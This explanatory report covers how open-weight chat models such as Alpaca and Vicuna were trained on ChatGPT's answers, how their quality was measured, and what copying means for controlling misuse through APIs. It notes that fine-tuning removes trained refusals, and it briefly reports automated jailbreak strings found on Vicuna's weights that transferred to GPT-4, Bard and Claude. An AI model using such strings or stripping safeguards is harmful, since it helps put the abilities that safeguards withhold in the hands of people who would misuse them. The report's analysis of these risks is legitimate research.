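# Open-weight models trained on ChatGPT's answers, and what they mean for controlling misuse

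## Background: how a chat model can be copied from its answers

A chat model is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The companies that build the strongest ones, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, mostly keep them on their own computers and let outsiders send requests and read the answers. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but it also works without the permission of the teacher's owner. In March 2023 a university team spent roughly $300 training an open model, Vicuna, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, and reported that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. If such results hold in general, they matter for safety as well as for business, because owners limit misuse mainly by controlling access to their models, and they cannot control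 access to a copy on someone else's computer.

### How developers make a chat model

Given a passage of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The capital of France is", after which a model might produce "Paris" and then a full stop. Models produce essays and computer programs in the same way.

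Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, turns it into an assistant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to work done after the initial training.

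Someone who wants a copy can skip the expensive stage by taking an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter, and fine-tuning it on the teacher's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes a proprietary chat model as two hidden assets, a base model and fine-tuning data. The teacher's answers can clearly stand in for the fine-tuning data. Most of the later dispute is about whether they can also make up for a weaker base model, which is much less clear.

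### What the owner of an API can control

Outsiders reach a proprietary model through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to the model on its owner's computers and returns the answers. They get text but not the weights, the training data or, in most cases, the probabilities behind each token, although Wolfe notes in *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution* that an API may return some of these as logarithms. Newer models also write out their reasoning step by step before the final answer, but owners often hide this reasoning trace. Google probably stopped showing the traces of its Gemini models because it feared distillation, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects.

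Because every request passes through the owner's computers, the owner can add safeguards at several points. It can fine-tune the model to refuse some requests, block harmful prompts and answers with filters, verify who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it went back to an earlier version of its model GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Despite such safeguards, users do get harmful answers from closed models with cleverly written prompts.

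Very little of a provider's control over misuse remains once someone downloads the weights. Whoever runs them can leave out the filters, and no one else can see the prompts or close an account. OpenAI cannot take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Trained refusals do remain in the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make this harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, also call release irreversible in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But they add that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They also list benefits of the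 lack of central control, including independent safety research and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines.

### Distillation by matching probabilities

The idea of compressing a large model by training a small one on its outputs dates from 2006, when, as *KDFP* (2026) recounts, Bucilua and colleagues introduced it. The name and the usual form come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Take a classifier that sorts images. For each class $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and it turns the scores into probabilities by

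$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The student, with probabilities $p_i$ of its own, trains to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i ,$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both models during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

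A student can learn more from a teacher's answers than from ordinary labels because the teacher also gives probabilities for the wrong answers. A label only identifies a picture as a cat. A teacher that gives cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02 (the numbers are from Fang and colleagues) also shows that this cat looks more like a fox than a dog. Such probabilities can even teach a student about a category it has never seen. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student on its teacher's answers. The student then answered "3" too rarely, so they corrected for this by an amount chosen using the test itself. After the correction, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in that test, although its only information about 3s was the small probability the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

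### Imitation from text alone

A language model is a classifier too, with the whole vocabulary as its classes, which the software runs again for every token. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer before position $t$, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for those of a student with parameters $\theta$. Matching at temperature 1, averaged over the answers that the teacher might give, means minimising for each prompt

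$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[-\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Nobody can compute this without $q$. Imitation, the usual word in 2023 for distillation from text answers alone, does without it. The copier collects answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and minimises the student's average negative log-probability on them:

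$$L_{\text{imit}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026) treats it as the standard method when the teacher is a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

The imitation loss is an estimate of the matching loss by sampling. Fix a prompt and the tokens so far. The teacher produces token $v$ next with probability $q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$, so the expected value of the single term $-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is

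$$-\sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and that is exactly the inner sum of the matching loss. Adding over positions and averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{imit}}(\theta)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{match}}(\theta; x_i).$$

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on machine translation, states the core of this in a footnote. Kim and Rush themselves trained on the best translation found by searching the teacher's probabilities, not on random samples. The temperature has to be 1 because at a higher temperature the target is a flattened version of $q$, which text drawn from $q$ does not estimate. If the owner generates answers at another temperature, the student learns the probabilities altered by that temperature instead.

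A sampled answer gives the student less information than the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 at some position. With matching, the student gets that number and the probabilities of all the alternatives, while one sampled answer gives it only one token. After 100 answers to the same prompt, the share with "Paris" would typically be within about four percentage points of 80%. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes the calculation with full probabilities as the less noisy estimator of the same quantity. For linear regression, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that the variance falls in proportion to $1/k$ when the copier collects $k$ answers per prompt. On a fixed set of prompts, a copier can therefore recover most of the information the API hides by paying for more answers.

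It cannot buy anything about prompts that nobody sent. A thousand answers to one question about Paris settle how the teacher handles that question and leave its chemistry untouched. Elsewhere the student has to rely on its base model and on whatever happens to carry over. The same reasoning says how to spend a budget. If a copier draws $m$ prompts at random from the full range of requests and collects $B$ answers in all, the variance of the estimated loss over that range is

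$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{B},$$

where the numerators measure how much the loss varies from prompt to prompt and from answer to answer. With $B$ fixed, only the choice of $m$ matters, and the best choice is a new prompt for every answer.

Broad imitation, which tries to copy a model's behaviour across all kinds of request, is therefore harder than targeted imitation, which copies it on one kind of task, such as judging the mood of tweets. Gudibande and colleagues point out that broad imitation needs an extremely diverse collection and a student able to absorb it and generalise as the teacher does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a further problem, called exposure bias. The student always continues the teacher's text in training but continues its own in use, where an early mistake can lead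 it into passages unlike any it has trained on, a problem that is worst in long tasks.

Researchers were copying models through APIs before chat models existed. Tramèr and colleagues extracted classifiers in 2016, and Wallace and colleagues imitated machine translation systems in 2020. The terms of most commercial APIs now forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. Distillation that breaches these terms is called unauthorised distillation, or a "distillation attack" by its opponents. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of such attacks, involving more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

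### Measuring how close a copy comes

Reports on copies often give the student's score as a percentage of the teacher's. That can flatter the method badly, because the base model had a score before anyone trained it on the teacher's answers. A better measure is the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}.$$

Suppose the base model scores 60 on some test, the teacher 80 and the student 64. Training on the teacher's answers closed only 20 percent of the gap (4 points out of 20), even though the student's score is 80 percent of the teacher's.

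Hinton and colleagues reported a figure of this kind in 2015. On a speech recognition task, a single network classified 58.9 percent of the sound frames correctly, and the average of ten networks classified 61.1 percent correctly. A single student trained on that average reached 60.8 percent, closing 86 percent of the gap. The student learned from full probabilities and had the same design as each of its ten teachers, so the figure is closer to a best case than to a forecast for chat models. The measure also becomes erratic when the teacher barely beats the base model, and negative when training on the answers makes the student worse. Each figure applies to only one test, since a student can close most of the gap in tone but almost none of it in chemistry.

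### The argument against relying on the API

The ease of imitation suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Whoever can query a model can collect its answers.
2. Training on those answers brings an open-weight model close to the teacher.
3. The copy carries no enforceable safeguards, and nobody can recall it.
4. Controls at the API therefore protect only until a copy appears.

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation could, in theory, distil any proprietary model, in which case open models would always keep up with commercial ones. They set out to test this premise. They also listed malicious users among those who might want a copy.

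Collecting answers was easy in 2023, when users had posted so many ChatGPT conversations on the web that a copier did not need an account. The difficulty still depends on how many answers a copier needs and what they cost, and an owner who closes suspicious accounts or hides reasoning traces may be able to make collection much more expensive. The argument depends mostly on the claim that training on answers brings the student close to the original, which is hard to assess without a specific test. General closeness may not be the right standard for misuse. A copy that is good at one dangerous task would be enough to defeat the controls, while a broad copy that has ChatGPT's manner but knows no more than its base model would add little danger.

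If the collected answers include refusals, the student may learn to refuse as well, though nobody can make later users keep that behavior. A copier also cannot collect answers that the teacher declined to give, so a dangerous ability has to come from the base model, from harmless answers that happen to teach it, or from answers to prompts that got past the owner's filters.

How long controls at the API can limit misuse depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Defenders have a chance to prepare if the controls hold for two years, but not if they hold for two weeks. A short lag would not prove that copying caused it, since the developers of open-weight models also train strong base models and do their own research. But the controls would stop working just as soon, whatever the cause.

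## March 2023: how Vicuna was made and scored

The copies that started this debate needed a strong base model that outsiders could retrain. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that users had posted them on several websites within a week. LLaMA had not been trained as an assistant, but Meta had already paid for the expensive stage of training, and a university group with a few hundred dollars could attempt the rest.

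### Alpaca, the first cheap copy

On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford published the first well-known attempt, *Alpaca* (2023). They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that customers could query through the API. Because they had no large stock of prompts, they also used text-davinci-003 to write those, with a method called self-instruct. They showed it examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and answers and asked it for more. This produced 52,000 different instructions, each with an answer, for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and cost less than $100.

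Five of the authors, all students, then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 58 percent. A bigger problem is that the prompts were everyday requests, such as writing an email or a social media post. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the next copy, pointed out that the best chatbots handled these prompts so well that people struggled to tell them apart. The near tie therefore doesn't show how Alpaca would compare with its teacher on harder requests.

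Taori and colleagues had already found that Alpaca invented facts more often than its teacher. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's because its teacher's were.

Alpaca's public demonstration had a filter for harmful content and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that let others recognise the model's output. The developers acknowledged that people could get around both once the weights were released, or by training their own model. They published the data and the recipe anyway because they judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk, and they asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. They later closed the demonstration, partly because the filter was inadequate.

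### Vicuna's data came from a public website

Vicuna followed on 30 March. The team came from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and published under the name LMSYS. Vicuna used a larger LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, and a different source of answers. The team downloaded about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT.

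The team therefore did not need to send ChatGPT any prompts. Thousands of ordinary users had each sent a few, so OpenAI had no suspicious account to close.

The conversations also suited the purpose because they contained real requests on many subjects, often with follow-up questions, whereas Alpaca's training set had single instructions that a model had written. But users chose which conversations to post and presumably favoured those they found interesting or impressive, so Vicuna may have looked somewhat better than a model trained on a random sample of ChatGPT's answers would have.

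### Training for one day

The team first converted the web pages to markdown, a plain-text format that keeps headings, lists and code blocks. It then removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations and cut long ones into segments that the model could process at once.

During training, only the chatbot's turns counted towards the loss. Write a conversation as user turns $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and chatbot turns $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The loss for that conversation is then

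$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_{k,t} \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_k, a_{k,<t}).$$

Vicuna's training used the imitation loss from the background section, with the conversation so far as the prompt. The user's messages were part of the input, but the loss did not count errors in predicting them. Otherwise, the model would also have been trained to imitate users.

LMSYS also raised the maximum length of a training text from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048, so that the model could learn from longer exchanges. Longer texts take much more memory because LLaMA compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text four times as long involves about sixteen times as many comparisons. To reduce memory use, the team used two standard techniques: flash attention, which makes the comparisons in blocks so that the chip never has to store the full table of them, and gradient checkpointing,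 which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed.

By the team's count, the training set was 40 times as large as Alpaca's, presumably measured by amount of text, since it had only about a third more items. The team rented spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies offer at a discount and can take back at any moment. A program called SkyPilot restarted interrupted runs and moved them to wherever machines were available. This cut the cost of one day on eight A100s from about $1,000 to $300. A smaller Vicuna with 7 billion parameters cost about $140. The training used no secret or unusual methods. The team's later paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), gives the settings for versions trained on up to 125,000 conversations: three passes through the data, 128 texts per update and a learning rate of 0.00002.

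The $300 covers only the last stage. According to LMSYS, LLaMA-13B took 135,000 GPU-hours to train, while eight chips running for a day use 192, so training the base model took about 700 times as much chip time as then training it on ChatGPT's answers. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimate the cost of a later Meta model by assuming that A100s cost $1 to $2 an hour. At those prices, LLaMA-13B would have cost between $135,000 and $270,000 to train. ChatGPT's answers cost nothing because other people had already obtained them. The Decoder's *Vicuna*, a news report from the time, gives this as the reason Vicuna cost half as much as Alpaca despite being almost twice the size.

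Imitating ChatGPT cost $300 for someone who already had a good base model and free data. That is still the relevant price for misuse as long as others keep publishing base models, but it is a poor guide to the cost of matching ChatGPT from scratch.

### Where the 92 percent comes from

The team used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, to score Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote the test questions in eight categories, including role play, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. The team picked ten questions per category and collected answers from five chatbots: Vicuna, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Alpaca and plain LLaMA. It then put Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's answer into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to give each a mark out of ten, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Finally, the team added up the marks over the 80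 questions.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a percentage of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92 |

The headline claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality" comes from the last row. Vicuna's total of 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693, which was rounded down to 90%. ChatGPT averaged 8.7 per question and Vicuna 8.0.

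The 92 percent is a ratio of GPT-4's marks out of ten, and it doesn't mean that Vicuna had 92 percent of ChatGPT's abilities. A ratio has that meaning only on a scale where zero means no ability, as zero kilograms means no weight, and GPT-4's marks are not on such a scale. Plain LLaMA, which had not been trained to answer questions, averaged 6.4. Its total was 74 percent of Vicuna's, so by the same reasoning LLaMA had about 68 percent of ChatGPT's abilities (74 percent of 92 percent) before it was trained on any ChatGPT answers.

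The published totals allow only a rough estimate of the share of the gap closed, because the team never compared LLaMA with ChatGPT directly. Taking LLaMA's 513 at face value gives

$$\frac{638 - 513}{693 - 513} = 69\%.$$

If LLaMA is placed 181 points below Vicuna, as in their direct comparison, its total falls to 457 and the share of the gap closed rises to 77 percent. Either result would be impressive for $300. But the gap is between a model with no training as an assistant and a trained assistant. Vicuna could close much of it by learning to answer the question in an orderly way and at suitable length, without learning any new facts.

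Vicuna's total score also depended on which model it was paired with. On the same 80 questions, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 704 points when its answers appeared beside Alpaca's and 638 when they appeared beside ChatGPT's. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 evidently scored each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it.

Scores for general quality can also hide outright failure. Suppose ChatGPT solves an arithmetic problem and scores 9, while Vicuna gives a clearly written but wrong solution and scores 7. Vicuna would then have 78 percent of ChatGPT's score without having solved the problem. This was a real risk in the test because LMSYS observed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, so it might have missed the error.

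A second result from the same test was much less favorable to Vicuna. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better on 36 of the 80 questions, or 45 percent, and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 44. If these ratings match the marks GPT-4 gave, Vicuna's deficit of 55 marks must come from those 44 questions, where it trailed by at least 1.25 marks on average. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can lose on most questions and still earn 92 percent of the other's total if it usually loses by a little. With only 80 questions, the margin of error on the 45 percent is about 11 percentage points either way, so the test could not show whether Vicuna was about even with ChatGPT or clearly worse.

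In a note marked by an asterisk in its headline, the team itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous work. It also warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, had limited ability to write code, and might get facts wrong or misidentify itself. The team had also not done enough to make the model safe. The online demonstration used OpenAI's moderation service to screen out inappropriate requests, but the team also released the model's weights, which did not include this filter. At first the weights worked only in combination with a copy of LLaMA-13B, which was not hard to get after the leak.

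### What people made of it in 2023

Later accounts of Vicuna's score did not always include the caveats. MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, an announcement from one of the partner universities, said the model had 90 percent of ChatGPT's "subjective quality" and concluded that it undermined the orthodoxy that larger models give better results. The test could not support that conclusion because it had not established that Vicuna's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT's. In December 2023, *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, a paper on the role of countries in the global south in governing AI, gave Vicuna's score as "92% quality relative to ChatGPT". It explained that GPT-4 had been the judge and reported the 45 percent figure, but it also called imitation one of the most effective ways to fine-tune new language models, a much stronger conclusion than the Vicuna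 team had drawn.

The best-known reaction came from a senior Google engineer, who circulated a memo in early April arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, making clear that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau.

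Sernau argued that open models were catching up because small changes to them were cheap and accumulated. He attributed much of this to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, which are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two much thinner tables, so the fine-tuned model uses $W + BA$. According to Sernau, this can make the update up to several thousand times smaller. People can then share their corrections and add new ones on top, such as one for conversation and another for reasoning. He expected the accumulated improvements to outweigh the advantage of a giant model that its owner could rarely afford to retrain.

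Whether that was right depends on how much fine-tuning can add to a small base model, and the memo contained little evidence on this. Sernau considered Vicuna's evaluation "suspect", though he thought the model clearly better than earlier ones. He also cited Koala, a similar model from Berkeley. In more than half of the comparisons with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference. Open Assistant, a model trained on data from volunteers, came within a few points of ChatGPT in a similar test. All these results concern which answer somebody liked better, so they only weakly support his statement that the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

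Sernau wrote that Google and OpenAI tried to control how people used their models, "but this control is a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. He noted that the Vicuna team had obtained ChatGPT's answers without going through the API and its restrictions. His argument about misuse is harder to refute than his commercial prediction, because a free model doesn't have to equal ChatGPT to be good enough for a particular misuse.

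The Verge reported in *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, although he had not read it in detail.

Policy researchers cited these models more carefully. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that governments should regulate the most capable models while companies are still developing them. One reason they gave was the "proliferation problem", meaning that dangerous abilities may spread quickly from the first developer to people whom no regulator can reach. Their table of examples pairs ChatGPT with Alpaca, which followed about three months later and cost less than $600. The table also includes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which outsiders took about two years to reproduce.

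A footnote to the Alpaca entry says that, according to the original work and later research, the method fails to match the larger model. Alpaca therefore did not meet the paper's own definition of reproduction, which requires at least the original's performance. It was evidence that a cheap imitation could follow quickly, but not that ChatGPT's abilities had spread in three months. The wider argument does not depend on Alpaca. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that models behind an API spread more slowly, but observed that others commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years.

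Seger and colleagues, writing in September 2023, examined the deliberate release of weights and recommended access through an API as one of the safer alternatives. They did not treat imitation as a way for dangerous models to spread. They discussed training small models on the outputs of stronger ones, but confused it with LoRA, which is a way to update parameters with little compute, whatever the training data. They counted this training as progress in applying AI rather than in its capabilities, because it builds on what existing models can already do. They also wrote that small models do not reliably show the abilities that emerge in the largest ones, even after fine-tuning on those models' outputs. If so, an API would protect the most dangerous abilities fairly well. But if imitation worked as well as the 92 percent suggested, people could also copy those abilities through an API.

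Vicuna weakened other companies' safeguards in one way that did not depend on its matching ChatGPT. Researchers used the open weights of Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama 2 to search automatically for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. Strings found this way also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

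## Mid-2023: stricter tests of the gap

Vicuna's developers replaced their "non-scientific" evaluation with two better tests within three months of the model's release. Meanwhile, another Berkeley group trained its own copies of ChatGPT, varying the data and the base model, to see what such copies learn. Both groups found that the copies matched ChatGPT's style of answering much more closely than its knowledge.

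### Two new tests

GPT-4 wrote the 80 single questions in the March test and marked the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes its replacements. For MT-Bench, the team wrote 80 harder questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and extraction (finding facts in a given text). Every question has a follow-up. In one case, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each of a model's 160 answers out of ten, and the score is the average. It marks only one model's answers at a time, so the score doesn't depend on a rival's answers, whereas Vicuna's score in March did.

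Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in late April, has no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and only then see the names. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how votes become ratings. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, which predicts that a model with rating $R_A$ will beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

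$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each vote, the rating of model A changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how much a single vote can change it. An unexpected win therefore raises the rating more than an expected one.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Vicuna-13B led the first table with a rating of 1169, when all nine models in it were open. Three weeks later its rating had fallen to 1054, not because the model had got worse but because GPT-4, Claude and other commercial models had been added. In December, LMSYS's update *Chatbot Arena* (2023) replaced the running calculation with one that fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

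### GPT-4 as a judge

An MT-Bench score is only as reliable as GPT-4's marking, so the team compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two people. The paper bases its claim of over 80 percent agreement on these figures, which exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person in 66 percent of cases and two people agreed in 63 percent, while random choice would give 33 percent.

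GPT-4 could thus stand in for a graduate student fairly well. But agreement ranged from about 70 percent when the models being compared were closely matched to almost 100 percent when they were very unequal, so GPT-4 was least reliable when a copy performed almost as well as its teacher.

One reason is that GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever answer it read first. The team had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed GPT-4 the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 percent of cases, chose whichever answer came first in 30 percent and whichever came second in 5 percent. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported the same bias on the 80 questions from March. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to ChatGPT's on 51 percent of them when it read Vicuna's first, but on only 24 percent when it read Vicuna's second.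 Against Alpaca, Vicuna won on 92.5 percent in either position. Order mattered little when one model was clearly better, but it could decide the comparison with ChatGPT, on which the claim of near parity depended.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This is still necessary with some newer judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

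To test whether model judges favour longer answers, the Vicuna team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each judged the padded version better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in only two. GPT-4 was evidently much less biased towards crude padding, but the test does not rule out a bias towards answers that are long and varied.

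The evidence on whether judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one 25 percent higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team thought it had too little data to decide. The question matters for imitation because a judge that favours its own style might also favour a student that has learned a similar one, though the team did not test this.

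GPT-4 was worst at marking mathematics. On ten problems, each judged twice with the two answers in swapped order, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Sometimes it could solve the problem but copied a mistake from the answer it was marking. For example, it correctly found that 19 whole numbers satisfy $|x+5| < 10$ when asked that question alone, but after reading an answer of 20, it repeated the error and picked that answer as the winner. When the team had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then refer to its own solution while marking, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

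### One copy, three results

In June the team published scores on both tests, together with scores on MMLU, an older test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, which draws on 42,000 votes, lists the base model, the copy and the teacher:

| Test | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5-turbo | Share of the gap closed |
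|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
| Arena rating | 826 | 1061 | 1130 | 77% |
| MMLU | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 22% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the API version of the model behind ChatGPT. This Vicuna had learned from 125,000 conversations, more than the 70,000 of the March version, and some of them were with GPT-4. The last column follows from the other three. For MMLU,

$$\frac{52.1 - 47.0}{70.0 - 47.0} = \frac{5.1}{23.0} = 22\%.$$

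Vicuna's scores as percentages of its teacher's would have hidden the difference, since they are 80 percent on MT-Bench and 74 percent on MMLU.

The Arena ratings are easier to picture as win rates. Vicuna trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 69 points, which gives it an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{69/400}} \approx 0.40.$$

Plain LLaMA trailed by 304 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 15 percent. Fine-tuning raised that rate to 40 percent, covering 72 percent of the distance to equality at 50 percent. The ratings give a similar figure, 77 percent, so the result does not depend much on the choice of scale.

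### Why the tests disagree

LLaMA's very low score on MT-Bench is a poor measure of its knowledge. In an example from the team's paper, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both answered correctly that the money supply grows when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Asked for three ways in which this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated three times that the money supply increases, while Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. A multiple-choice test would have included only the first question, on which the two models would have scored the same. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA even scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than the 7-billion-parameter version (2.61 against 2.74), although it answered 47.0 percent of MMLU correctly and the smaller model 35.2 percent.

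Learning to behave as an assistant takes very little data, as the team found when it trained LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT text:

| Training data | Tokens | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| First exchange of every conversation | 184 million | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| All conversations in full | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

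Training on the 3,000 selected conversations, about 1 percent of the text, closed 62 percent of the gap to GPT-3.5-turbo on MT-Bench, and adding the other 99 percent barely improved that result. On MMLU, the small set closed only 6 percent of the gap and the full set 34 percent. The small set helped little on MMLU even though the team had chosen conversations with several answers from GPT-4, a better teacher.

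MT-Bench results show a similar split. In mathematics, LLaMA-13B won 7.5 percent of its comparisons with the other models, Vicuna 18.0 percent and GPT-3.5 63.8 percent, so Vicuna closed 19 percent of the gap between LLaMA-13B and GPT-3.5. In science and technology, the figures were 6.8, 47.0 and 52.8 percent, and Vicuna closed 87 percent of the gap. This may be because a fluent explanation of a scientific idea can satisfy a judge, while a mathematical answer is either right or wrong.

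Voters in the Arena had little chance to notice when a model lacked knowledge. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) acknowledges that visitors asked few hard questions and often could not tell which answer to those questions was better. Voters also punished refusals more than subtle mistakes. LMSYS roughly estimated that Google's PaLM 2 lost 20.9 percent of its battles because it declined to answer. A copy can presumably gain on its teacher in such a vote just by refusing less.

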